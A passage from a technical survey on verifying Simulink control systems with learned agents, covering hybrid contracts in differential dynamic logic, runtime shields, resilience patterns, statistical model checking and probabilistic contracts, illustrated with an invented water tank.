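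MathWorks' own verification tool is Simulink Design Verifier. MathWorks' *Unsupported Simulink Blocks in Analysis* lists Descriptor State-Space as the only block from the Continuous library that the tool supports in release R2026b. The tool therefore does not support the Integrator, which computes the tank's level. According to MathWorks' *Supported and Unsupported Simulink Blocks*, the tool can replace an unsupported block with a stub that keeps the block's interface but ignores its behavior. If a stub replaced the Integrator, the level would no longer depend on the pump or on demand, so the analysis could not show that the tank is safe.

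An engineer could replace the Integrator with the running sum's Add and Delay blocks, but the analysis would then miss a level that drops below 1 m and recovers within the hour, as a shield from a finite game would. MathWorks' *Support Limitations for Simulink Software Features* adds that the tool accepts only fixed-step solvers and no algebraic loops, in which a block's output feeds back into its own input at the same instant. Without its Delay block, the running sum would contain such a loop.

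### Replacing the agent with a contract

Herber's group at the University of Münster translates the continuous part as well. Its tool, Simulink2dL, turns a diagram into a hybrid program in differential dynamic logic (dL), the logic behind the ModelPlex monitors. The tool is open-source. A large diagram leads to a large program, and *Contract Based Verification of Hybrid Simulink Models with Differential Dynamic Logic*, the abstract of a talk on the method, acknowledges that proofs in KeYmaera X cost a lot of effort and require expertise. The group therefore divides the diagram into parts. The University of Münster's *Service-oriented Abstraction and Verification of Hybrid Simulink Models with Simulink2dL* describes five steps:

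1. Choose parts of the diagram that can stand alone, and write a hybrid contract for each.
2. Translate each part with Simulink2dL.
3. Prove in KeYmaera X that the part fulfils its contract.
4. Build a model of the whole system in which the contracts replace the parts.
5. Prove the safety property for this smaller model.

A hybrid contract describes a part with two dL formulas, an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs and how they change over time. Engineers can reuse the part in another design without repeating its proof.

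A neural network is poorly suited to the third step. *Formal Verification of Intelligent Hybrid Systems that are Modeled with Simulink* (Adelt, Liebrenz and Herber, 2021) therefore defines a contract for the agent and proves the system safe on the assumption that the agent keeps to it. The method automatically derives a runtime monitor from the contract to check that the agent complies. In the translated program, the RL Agent block becomes a statement that picks any action the contract permits, so the proof remains valid when the network changes, as with ModelPlex.

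### The tank's contract

The group's own water example has the same structure as the invented town tank, since its agent also picks an inflow and a limit on the supply. A translation of the town tank in the same style, with a pump that never fails, looks like this:

```
agent:  if (c ≥ T) { i := *;  s := *;
                     ?(0 ≤ i ≤ 2  ∧  0 ≤ s ≤ 2  ∧  h + (i − s)·T ≥ 1);
                     c := 0 }
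flow:   d := *;  ?(0 ≤ d ≤ s)
plant:  { h′ = i − d,  c′ = 1  &  c ≤ T }
```

Here T is the sample time of one hour, and the clock c measures the time since the last decision. The equation h′ = i − d represents the Integrator. The condition c ≤ T stops the plant when the hour is over, so the agent can't miss a decision. The program starts with h ≥ 1 and c = T, and repeats any number of times.

The contract for the agent is the test in the second line. In the worst case the town draws its full cap for the whole hour, which changes the level by (i − s)·T. The agent must therefore choose i and s so that

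h + (i − s)·T ≥ 1.

At 2.5 m this permits inflow 2 with cap 2, because the pump replaces everything the town draws. It forbids only one of the 15 pairs, inflow 0 with cap 2.

The plant may stop at any moment and the loop may start again, so demand can change in the middle of an hour. The invariant therefore has to ensure that the water lasts until the next decision. It consists of h ≥ 1 and

h + (i − s)·(T − c) ≥ 1,

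which is the contract with the full hour replaced by the time that is left. The left side changes at the rate (i − d) − (i − s) = s − d, and this is never negative because demand can't exceed the cap. The inequality therefore stays true throughout the hour. If i is smaller than s, it also implies that h is at least 1. If not, the level can't fall at all.

Now let the pump fail. The flow line gets a nondeterministic choice that sets the actual inflow to either i or 0. The worst case is then an hour without inflow, and the contract becomes

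h − s·T ≥ 1.

This is the test from the earlier dL proof, so at 2.5 m it again forbids inflow 2 with cap 2 and limits the cap to 1.5. The two contracts differ more when the tank is low:

| Level | Pairs permitted if the pump never fails | Pairs permitted if it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 9 | 3 |
| 1.5 m | 11 | 6 |
| 2 m | 13 | 9 |
| 2.5 m | 14 | 12 |
| 3 m and above | 15 | 15 |

The last column has the same numbers as the exact game, although here the pump may also stop and restart within the hour.

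Each contract is correct for its own model, so KeYmaera X will accept either one and will not warn an engineer who forgets the failure line.

To turn the monitor into a shield, an engineer can replace every rejected action with a cap of zero, as in the earlier designs.

### A robot among other robots

The main example in the 2021 study is a robot in a factory with other moving robots, called opponents. The learned controller picks the robot's speed and direction, and the goal is to prove that no collision occurs. The University of Münster lists separate proofs for factories with two and with six opponents, as well as a version with two opponents and a disturbed sensor.

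The robot has a contract for each opponent. The proofs for additional opponents are analogous to one another, so an engineer can add opponents with little new thinking and without the growth in states that limits games on a grid.

The other robots have contracts too. One limits their speed, and another forbids them to collide with the learned robot. The second is necessary because the learned robot can stop but can't prevent another machine from running into it. The proof of collision freedom therefore applies to factories where the other robots also satisfy their contracts, and a forklift with a human driver would need its own contract.

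KeYmaera X passes purely arithmetic questions to an outside program. The group used Mathematica for most of these proofs and the solver Z3 for the rest. An error in either program could lead to a false proof, even though the prover's own core is small.

### Contracts that engineers can reuse

Writing a new contract and invariant for every machine takes time, although many of the problems are alike. In 2022 Adelt, Herber and a colleague published contract patterns for recurring problems, with advice on how to derive the invariants. The basic pattern keeps a quantity above or below a threshold. The agent must choose an action that keeps the quantity from crossing the threshold before the next decision, even under the system's worst-case reaction. The engineer supplies the quantity, the threshold and the worst-case reaction.

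For the tank, the worst-case reaction is h + (i − s)·T or, with failures, h − s·T. For a robot, it is the distance that remains if the opponent approaches at full speed. Suppose the two are 2 m apart and must stay at least 1 m apart, the opponent moves at up to 1 m/s, and the agent decides every half second. The gap may shrink by at most 1 m in that half second, a closing speed of 2 m/s, so the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s. If no speed satisfies the condition, the contract allows the robot to stop.

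Keeping a value within a range means enforcing two thresholds. If the town's tank must also not overflow at 4 m, the worst case is an hour without demand, which adds the condition h + i·T ≤ 4. At 2.5 m this forbids an inflow of 2, and together with the rule for failures it leaves 8 of the 15 pairs. The University of Münster lists proofs that use such patterns for cruise control, a water tank, temperature control and a home battery. These examples suggest that the patterns cover a good variety of small control problems, though the group that designed the patterns also chose the examples.

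### Proving that service continues

A water tank that cuts off the town's supply at the first sign of trouble is safe but not very useful. In *Reusable Specification Patterns for Verification of Resilience in Autonomous Hybrid Systems*, Adelt, Mensing and Herber (2024) set out to prove that a system stays safe and also keeps providing as much service as it can. They use their own versions of the water system and the factory robot, based on examples from MathWorks.

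Their first set of patterns describes stressors, the events that disturb a system. There are four kinds:

- Discrete noise changes a signal, such as a sensor reading, by an unknown amount within limits.
- Continuous noise changes a rate. Examples are a leak in the tank or a robot whose wheels slip.
- A failure replaces a component's normal behavior with faulty behavior, for instance by setting the inflow to zero.
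- A delay makes the agent act later than planned.

Each pattern adds possible behavior to the model and never removes any. For example, the noise added to a signal must be allowed to be zero. Otherwise the new model would exclude the undisturbed system, and a proof about the new model would not cover that system.

Each stressor changes the worst-case reaction. If the agent can act up to δ late, the tank's contract without pump failures becomes h + (i − s)·(T + δ) ≥ 1. At 2.5 m with the pump switched off, a delay of up to 15 minutes lowers the largest cap the contract allows from 1.5 to 1.2.

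The second idea is to define a small number of service levels, such as full, degraded and none. Each level has a range of actions and two safety thresholds. The system must stay above the higher threshold when stress is low and above the lower one when stress is high. For pump failures, stress is low when the pump works and high when it doesn't.

Suppose the town tank offers a cap of 1.5 at full service, 0.5 at degraded service and zero at no service. These numbers are again invented. Let 3 m be the threshold for full service, 1.5 m the threshold for degraded service and 1 m the absolute minimum. The resilience contract for full service then has two parts:

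h + (i − 1.5)·T ≥ 3 and h − 1.5·T ≥ 1.5.

The water level stays high enough for full service if the pump works, and enough water remains for degraded service if it fails. The contract for degraded service has the same form, with a cap of 0.5 and thresholds of 1.5 and 1 m. Each hour, the program checks the service levels from highest to lowest and uses the first one that permits an action. The table shows a three-hour outage in which the town always draws its full cap. After the repair, the agent runs the pump at inflow 1.

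| Hour | Level at the start | Pump | Service | Cap | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m | fails | full | 1.5 | 1.5 m |
| 2 | 1.5 m | out | degraded | 0.5 | 1 m |
| 3 | 1 m | out | none | 0 | 1 m |
| 4 | 1 m | works | none | 0 | 2 m |
| 5 | 2 m | works | degraded | 0.5 | 2.5 m |
| 6 | 2.5 m | works | degraded | 0.5 | 3 m |

Full service is available again in the seventh hour, but the thresholds alone don't ensure this. An agent could leave the pump off from the fourth hour on to save electricity. The level would stay at 1 m, every threshold would hold, and the town would never get water again. Adelt and colleagues therefore add a recovery pattern, which requires the level to rise by at least a fixed amount in every hour without stress. With a minimum rise of 0.5 m, the tank climbs from 1 m to 3 m in at most four working hours.

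Service levels also allow a limited guarantee of the minimum supply, which no worst-case shield could guarantee in full. If an outage begins at full service, an operator can make a provable promise of at least 0.5 m/h for the first two hours.

### Ten properties and their proofs

A guarantee about the first two hours of an outage depends on when the pump failed, which can't be determined from the current water level and time alone. Adelt and colleagues therefore add observers, extra variables that record events without influencing them. The observers store the time, the water level and the current supply when the pump fails, and the time of the repair when it works again.

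With these variables they formulated ten properties and proved all of them in KeYmaera X. Four concern the water system with pump failures:

- If the pump failed during full service and has been out for less than a given time, the system still provides degraded service.
- Once the pump has worked for a given time, the system provides at least degraded service.
- Once the pump has worked for a given time, the system provides full service.
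- The water never falls below the minimum level, even if that means no supply.

The other six properties concern the robot. As long as delays stay small, the robot either keeps enough distance for an opponent to evade it or stops. If a large delay has occurred, the robot stops before it gets dangerously close. If delays become small again while the opponent is far enough away, the first guarantee applies again. Two similar properties cover sensor noise, and the last covers severe drift. The robot has no recovery guarantee, because an opponent could stand in its way forever.

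The two recovery properties of the water system were the hardest to prove. The proof for degraded service took 169 manual steps and about two person-days, and the proof for full service took 259 steps and about three person-days. Each of the other proofs took less than one person-day, so all ten took less than 13 in total. Recovery is harder to prove because it depends on many decisions in a row, whereas a threshold only has to hold until the next decision.

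Thirteen days is not much for a critical water supply, but the work was done by experts on small models, using patterns they had designed themselves. Adelt and colleagues caution that the number of proof steps is only a rough measure of effort, since a clever invariant can shorten a proof. Their evaluation consists of these proofs and doesn't measure how well a trained agent performs under the contracts.

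### The cost of leaving out probabilities

None of the stressors has a probability. Adelt and colleagues chose this deliberately, because the distributions are often unavailable or hard to obtain.

The operator loses some performance as a result. If the pump never fails, the agent can offer the town a cap of 2 m/h at any level from 1 to 4 m, provided it runs the pump. With the contract for failures, it can do so only from 3 m upwards. An agent that pumps at night, when electricity is cheap, can therefore use only 1 m of the tank as storage without restricting the town, instead of 3 m.

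Blohm and colleagues point out that no established method exists for including statistical information, such as a failure rate, in contracts. Ordinary contracts can be combined by simple logic, but contracts with probabilities would also have to describe how failures depend on one another. If each of two parts meets its contract with probability 99 per cent, the probability that both do is 98.01 per cent if their failures are independent, but could be anywhere from 98 to 99 per cent if they are not. With 50 such parts, the range is 50 to 99 per cent.

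### What engineers still do by hand

The Münster work partly solves the problem of giving worst-case guarantees for Simulink models. Its method, available since 2021, starts from a diagram with an RL Agent block and ends with a monitor for the agent and a safety proof for the whole system. Blohm and colleagues build on this study, so they can't mean it when they say that shielding approaches don't directly support Simulink.

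The translation and the derivation of the monitor are largely automatic, but engineers have to choose the parts of the diagram, write the contracts, find the invariants and guide the proofs. The translated models available for download from the University of Münster don't include the assumptions and guarantees needed to verify the contracts, so users have to add them. In the 2024 study, Adelt and colleagues leave integrating stressors and service levels into Simulink2dL for future work. They also plan to write guidelines for choosing the service levels and their thresholds.

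Formal specifications take a long time to write and require expertise. A later paper by Adelt, Farrell and colleagues, *Defining Contracts for Autonomous Hybrid Systems in Structured Natural Language*, therefore lets engineers write contracts in restricted English. Work on reusable parts has also continued, and Adelt was due to defend a doctoral thesis titled *Reusable Abstractions for Deductive Verification of Autonomous Hybrid Systems* in June 2026.

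Some of the information the contract needs isn't in the diagram. Suppose the town replaces its pump with two smaller ones of 1 m/h each. If at most one can be out of service at a time and the agent runs both, the worst-case inflow is 1 m/h, and the contract becomes h + (1 − s)·T ≥ 1. At 2.5 m the agent may offer the full cap of 2 again. But if both pumps share a power line, they can fail together, and the old limit of 1.5 still applies. A Simulink model of the water flow would look the same in both cases.

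## Random failures in Simulink: evidence from simulation and stochastic automata

The Münster contracts account for pump failure by assuming that the pump could fail in any hour. An engineer who knows how often the pump fails can include that rate in the Simulink diagram, using blocks that draw random values. The failures then vary from one simulation to the next, and the share of runs in which a given problem occurs estimates its probability. Statistical model checking (SMC) gives a margin of error for that estimate.

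### What a batch of runs can establish

SMC needs a simulator, a time limit for each run and a property that a program can check on a single run. For the invented town tank, the property could be "the level drops below 1 m within 100 hours". If x of n independent runs have the property, the estimate is p̂ = x/n. One common way to put an interval around it is the Wilson interval, which runs between the two values of

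(p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If 50 of 1,000 runs violate the limit, the interval runs from 3.8 to 6.5 per cent. If no run violates it, the upper end is z²/(n + z²), or roughly 3.84/n. The simpler textbook interval would shrink to exactly zero in that case, as if a clean record proved that violations were impossible.

About 9,600 runs are enough to estimate any probability to within one percentage point, whatever the size of the model. SMC can therefore handle models that are far too large to solve exactly as a game.

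The result holds only for the time limit and the probability distributions in the model. The simulator also needs a rule, called a scheduler, for making every choice that the model leaves open. If the town may draw any amount up to its cap, the scheduler picks the amount, and the estimate is valid only for that scheduler.

### Early statistical work on Simulink

Eleven years before the thesis plan, Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke (2013) used SMC to get statistical guarantees for a Simulink model of a fault-tolerant fuel controller with random faults, in *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking with Application to Stateflow/Simulink Verification*. Their method starts with a probability distribution over the unknown violation probability p, updates it after each run, and can stop sampling once the evidence is strong enough. With a uniform starting distribution, 298 runs of the tank without a violation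 would make it 95 per cent probable that p is below 1 per cent. A more optimistic starting distribution would need fewer runs, so an engineer has to justify the choice. Zuliani and colleagues report that their technique was faster than the best statistical methods of the time.

*Statistical Model Checking with Changes and Simulink* made Plasma Lab, a statistical model checking tool, available as a Simulink library. It also introduced an algorithm that is closer to a monitor because it detects emergent behavior at runtime.

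In *Modeling Uncertainty*, Blohm and colleagues list several other Simulink models with random parts, including a power plant with failures, repairs and gradual degradation, and an aircraft elevator whose three hydraulic circuits fail according to Poisson processes. They object that each model handles uncertainty in its own case-specific way, and that all the analysis is done by slow simulation inside Simulink. They also describe a translation from Simulink to Uppaal SMC, the statistical tool in the Uppaal family. The analysis then runs outside Simulink, but the translation ignores random blocks, so every transition in the translated model has probability one and random failures can't be studied.

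None of this work puts a learned controller in the diagram.

### Learning behind a proved contract

Members of the Münster group combined proof, statistics and learning in 2022, using a water distribution system with pumps that can fail. Adelt, Bruch and colleagues, in *Shielded Learning for Resilience and Performance Based on Statistical Model Checking* (2023), brought the approach to Simulink. It works as follows:

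1. Model the failures and repairs in Simulink as random events.
2. For the proof only, replace them with a nondeterministic choice that allows every pattern of failures and repairs. Prove in dL that the system is safe if the agent keeps to its hybrid contract.
3. Use the contract as a shield, so that the agent can choose only safe actions.
4. Train the agent on simulations with random failures, rewarding good performance.
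5. Estimate the trained agent's performance from further simulations.

The last two steps build on *Learning optimal decisions for stochastic hybrid systems* (2021), in which Niehage, Hartmanns and Remke looked for the decisions that make a temporal logic formula most likely to hold. Their learner receives only a coarse version of the state, but the simulation stays continuous. For the tank, the learner might receive the level rounded to half a metre while the simulator tracks it exactly. Rounding can therefore lead to worse decisions, but it does not distort the final estimate of how likely the formula is to hold under the learned decisions, which may not be the best possible.

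In the water study, the agent had a fixed energy budget. It learned to switch off pumps when demand was low and to limit the supply when a failure required it. The contract kept the water level safe during and after training.

### What the proof leaves to the statistics

The tank example shows why the shield alone is not enough. Suppose the town wants 1 m/h and the contract for possible pump failures, h − s ≥ 1, applies. The shield permits one agent to keep the tank at 4 m and another to keep it at 2 m. When the pump fails, the first agent can supply the town for three more hours and the second for one.

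How much this matters depends on the repair time. Suppose the pump has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each working hour, and a broken pump has a 50 per cent chance of being repaired each hour. The pump then fails about 86 times a year. Half of the outages last more than one hour, and one in eight lasts more than three, on average. If the tank refills between outages, the first agent leaves the town without water for about 21 hours a year and the second for about 86.

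| Statement about the first agent | Evidence | Valid after retraining? | Valid if repairs take longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level never drops below 1 m | Proof and shield | Yes | Yes |
| The town has no water for about 21 hours a year | Probabilities (in a larger model, simulation) | No | No |

If repairs took ten hours on average instead of two, the first agent would leave the town without water for about 580 hours a year. The shield would still permit the same actions, because its contract comes from a worst-case proof that doesn't use probabilities. The failure rate affects only which of the safe actions the agent learns to prefer.

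The proof covers the simulated system only if the nondeterministic model allows everything the random one can do. For example, if the pump in the nondeterministic model can only be on or off, but the simulated pump can also leak water back out of the tank, the simulation can violate a limit that the proof seems to guarantee.

Adelt and colleagues' paper appeared in December 2023, eleven months before the thesis plan. It covers a Simulink model, a learned agent and random failures. Its performance results have a statistical guarantee, while its safety guarantee comes entirely from the worst-case proof.

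### Blocks for failure, noise and wear

The thesis plan proposed to translate Simulink models into stochastic hybrid automata (SHA), the kind of model the Aalborg researchers use for their sampled shields. Programs other than Simulink could then analyse the result. Blohm, Herber and Remke (2025), in *Towards Quantitative Analysis of Simulink Models Using Stochastic Hybrid Automata*, took the first step with a manual translation for a subset of blocks. It could handle random behavior only in the form of simplified models of failure and repair.

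*Modeling Uncertainty* extends the translation and adds a library of Simulink subsystems for random behavior. Engineers can use them like ordinary blocks and set the distributions in a dialog box.

- A stochastic timer draws a random duration and counts down to zero.
- A stochastic switch alternates between two input signals, with a timer for each.
- Stochastic sampling passes on a signal only at random moments, like an unreliable sensor.
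- Stochastic noise adds a normally distributed error at fixed intervals.
- Discrete ageing weakens a signal in steps at random times until a repair begins.
- Continuous ageing weakens a signal steadily and can pause at random.

A stochastic switch is enough to model the tank's pump. Its first input is the inflow the agent requested, and its second is zero. The first timer sets how long the pump works before it fails, and the second sets how long the repair takes. Since the timers run in continuous time, the pump can stop at any moment, not just on the hour.

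The discrete ageing block can represent a worn pump. If the full inflow is 2 m/h and the pump loses 10 per cent of that at each step, the inflow over five steps is 2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2 m/h, and then the repair begins.

The timer offers two distributions, the uniform and a folded normal that starts at zero. It doesn't offer the exponential, which describes a part with a constant failure rate. The folded normal suits a part that wears out, because the risk of failure rises with age. With an average of 100 hours between failures, the pump's hourly risk is about 0.6 per cent just after a repair and about 1.1 per cent after 100 hours of operation. A single continuous clock measures the pump's age, whereas a Markov decision process would need a separate state for every hour.

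### From blocks to one automaton

The translation represents each block with a template, which is a small automaton with inputs and outputs. Signal lines become synchronized jumps, so when one block changes its output, the connected blocks receive the new value in the same instant. Combining all the templates gives a single automaton for the whole diagram.

The automaton can contain two kinds of distribution. A delay kernel determines when a jump happens, and a reset kernel determines the variables' values afterwards. Each random delay has its own clock, which runs only while the corresponding jump is possible. The jump happens when the clock reaches the time drawn for it.

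For the tank, the translation would add random clocks to the two modes for a working and a failed pump. One clock runs until the pump fails, and another runs from then until the pump is repaired.

Blohm and colleagues analysed the resulting automata with modes, an SMC program from the Modest Toolset, and compared the results with simulations of the original diagrams. Both analyses used Wilson intervals at 95 per cent confidence, and every run lasted 100 time units.

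### A thermostat with an unreliable sensor

In the first case study, a room starts at 21 degrees and cools by 0.03 degrees per time unit. The controller should start heating at 20.5 degrees and cooling at 21.5. But sensor readings get through at random intervals of 10 to 20 time units, so the heating can start late. The table gives the probability that the temperature falls to a given value during the run.

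| Temperature | Simulink, 5,000 runs | modes, 9,704 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or below | 0.0652 to 0.0795 | 0.0497 to 0.0589 |
| 20.2 or below | 0.4454 to 0.4730 | 0.4463 to 0.4663 |
| 20.4 or below | 0.7262 to 0.7506 | 0.7322 to 0.7498 |
| 20.5 or below | 0.9992 to 1 | 0.9997 to 1 |

Blohm and colleagues report that the intervals from modes lie within those from Simulink, but this holds only for the last three rows. In the first row, the intervals don't overlap, and the Simulink estimate is about a third higher. If both programs were simulating the same system, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 30,000 comparisons.

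The exact probability is easy to work out for this row. The room reaches 20.5 degrees after 16.7 time units and 20 degrees after 33.3, unless a reading gets through in between. The first reading must therefore come before 16.7 and the second after 33.3. Both delays are uniform between 10 and 20, so the probability is

(10/3)² / (2 · 10²) = 1/18 ≈ 0.0556.

If a reading starts the heating in time, the room warms up and doesn't cool back to 20 degrees until after time 100, so later dips don't count. The exact value lies inside the interval from modes and outside the one from Simulink.

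The error therefore seems to be in the Simulink runs, not the translation. The solver's fixed steps of 0.05 time units are probably too small to explain it, because even a delay of two steps would raise the probability only to about 0.059. Random seeds that are not independent could be a cause, but Blohm and colleagues don't discuss this gap.

### An energy meter with two switches

The second case study is a meter for two devices that switch on and off at random and draw 400 units of power when both are on. Blohm and colleagues estimated the total energy used and the time spent at full load.

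For the probability of a total of at least 16,000 units, Simulink gave an interval of 0.0050 to 0.0097 and modes gave 0.0043 to 0.0074. The paper suggests that slight differences in how the programs draw random values may explain the discrepancy, but it is less than one standard error, so chance alone could explain it. By contrast, the gap in the thermostat study is about four standard errors.

Across the two studies, the programs agree on seven of eight properties, and the calculation above supports the result from modes on the eighth. This is good evidence for the random timer, switch and sampling block templates, but neither study includes the noise or ageing blocks.

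Neither study includes a learned controller. An engineer could add one by connecting the automaton to the controller's network and running the network at every decision, or by replacing the network with a contract. The contract would again allow several actions, so the analysis would need a scheduler to choose among them, and the estimate might not apply to the real agent.

### The price of rare events

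The thermostat runs took 1,802 seconds in Simulink, while modes did nearly twice as many in 0.3 seconds, making it about 12,000 times faster per run. This speed difference matters most for rare failures. The table shows how many runs without a violation are needed to reach a given upper bound on the probability of a violation, and how long they would take at the speeds measured for the thermostat.

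| Upper bound per run | Runs without a violation | Time in Simulink | Time in modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 10,000 | 5,000 | 30 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 384,000 | 1.6 days | 12 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3.84 million | 16 days | 2 minutes |
| 1 in a billion | 3.84 billion | 44 years | 33 hours |

The case in the first row occurred in the energy study, where the devices never spent 30 time units at full load in 5,000 Simulink runs. The upper end of the interval for the probability was 0.0008. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes 3.84 million runs if there are no violations, and about 5.7 million if there is one.

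A neural network could remove much of the speed advantage. If the tank's agent makes 100 decisions per run and each takes a tenth of a millisecond, the network alone needs 10 milliseconds per run, about 300 times as long as a whole run of the thermostat in modes. Establishing the bound of one in a million would then take about 11 hours, still far less than 16 days.

Rare-event simulation needs fewer runs because it makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate. For example, four failed hours in a row defeat the tank's shield designed for three-hour outages. At a 1 per cent failure rate, their probability is 10⁻⁸, so ordinary simulation would need 100 million attempts on average to see them once. If the simulator raises the failure probability to 50 per cent, they occur in one attempt out of 16. Each occurrence is then weighted by (0.01/0.5)⁴ = 1.6 · 10⁻⁷, so the estimate still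 averages 10⁻⁸. With ten thousand attempts, its standard error is about 4 per cent of the true value.

A sampled shield computed with a raised failure rate doesn't need to be corrected for that rate, but an estimate would be far off without the correction. In a large model, it can also be hard to know which events to make more common. The *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025), on tools for stochastic models, cites work by Remke and others on rare-event simulation for stochastic hybrid systems.

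### Simulation compared with calculated probabilities

Some programs calculate the probability from the automaton's equations. *Stochastic Hybrid Automata for Power Profile Modeling in Energy Systems* (Willemsen, Remke and Hurink, 2026) compares two of them against simulation, using a model of a home battery that has to supply household appliances. Like the tank, the battery has a level that must not drop too far while demand varies at random.

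In the first example, a 200 Wh battery delivers 30 watts for two hours, 20 watts for about an hour and then 30 watts for a random time between two and five hours. It runs out if the last stretch is longer than about four hours, which happens in roughly a third of cases. In the second example, two appliances draw on the battery independently. The table shows the estimated probability that the battery runs out and the computing time.

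| Program | Method | One combined schedule | Two separate appliances |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealySt | Reachability calculation | 0.34 (2.6 s) | 0.62 (138 s) |
| prohver | Safe upper bound | 0.36 (7.5 s) | 0.76 (510 s) |
| modes | One million simulations | 0.33 to 0.34 (2.7 s) | 0.62 (3.3 s) |

Only prohver gives a guaranteed upper bound, and for two appliances that bound is well above the other estimates. The number of modes in the automaton roughly doubles with each added appliance, which makes the calculation harder for larger systems.

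The result also depended on the battery model. With a more realistic model, in which part of the charge becomes available only gradually, the probability rose from about 0.34 to 0.40 for the combined schedule and from 0.62 to 0.67 for the two appliances. A million runs make the statistical error tiny but don't correct for an inaccurate battery model. Of the three programs, only modes produced results for the more realistic model, and it took 136 seconds on the combined schedule. The study uses neither Simulink models nor a learned controller.

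### Contracts with probabilities

SMC simulates the whole system at once, so changing any component means rerunning every simulation. Contracts avoid this for worst-case proofs, and several researchers have tried to add probabilities to contracts.

In *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008), a component satisfies a contract "with level α" if the probability that a run meets the contract's assumption but breaks its guarantee is at most 1 − α. Some inputs have probability distributions and the rest are nondeterministic. For the tank, an engineer could give the pump a failure rate and still assume the worst case for the town's demand.

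*ScenicProver* (2025) applies a similar idea to systems with learned components. A contract is a pair of temporal formulas, and the result is the probability that a run satisfies the contract. The contracts use the Scenic language, so an engineer with a Simulink diagram would have to rewrite the model.

A high probability of satisfying such a contract can be misleading. Suppose the contract assumes that the pump fails during the run and guarantees that the town still gets at least 0.5 m/h. If the pump fails in 1 per cent of runs and the supply is too low in half of those, the system satisfies the contract with probability 99.5 per cent, because every run without a failure counts as a success. An operator who wants to know how often the town gets enough water when the pump fails needs the 50 per cent figure instead.

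Component contracts are useful only if together they imply the requirement for the whole system. *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)*, by Hampus and Nyberg, addresses how to check this. Their example requires the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours to stay below 0.05. If the tank can become unsafe only when the pump or the valve fails, keeping each failure probability below 0.025 over that period is enough, because the two add up to less than 0.05 even if the failures are related. For systems with backups, where an accident requires several failures, adding the probabilities is far too cautious.

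The Münster group worked on the problem with Martin Fränzle and Paul Kröger. Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues presented *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) at the ISoLA conference in 2024.

Modular reasoning about probabilities is also a central aim of SApPHIRe, a project that the German Research Foundation is funding from 2026 to 2029. The University of Münster's *A Systematic Approach for Provably correct Hybrid systems that are Intelligent* lists three goals: models of uncertainty that work for both proofs and statistics, a way to divide whole-system requirements into service levels, and strategies for adding learned components safely. According to the project description, proofs often ignore real uncertainties or make overly conservative assumptions, while statistical methods cover only certain classes of systems and limited periods. For the tank,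 a combined method might prove that the level never drops below 1 m and also give the probability of full service during the next year.
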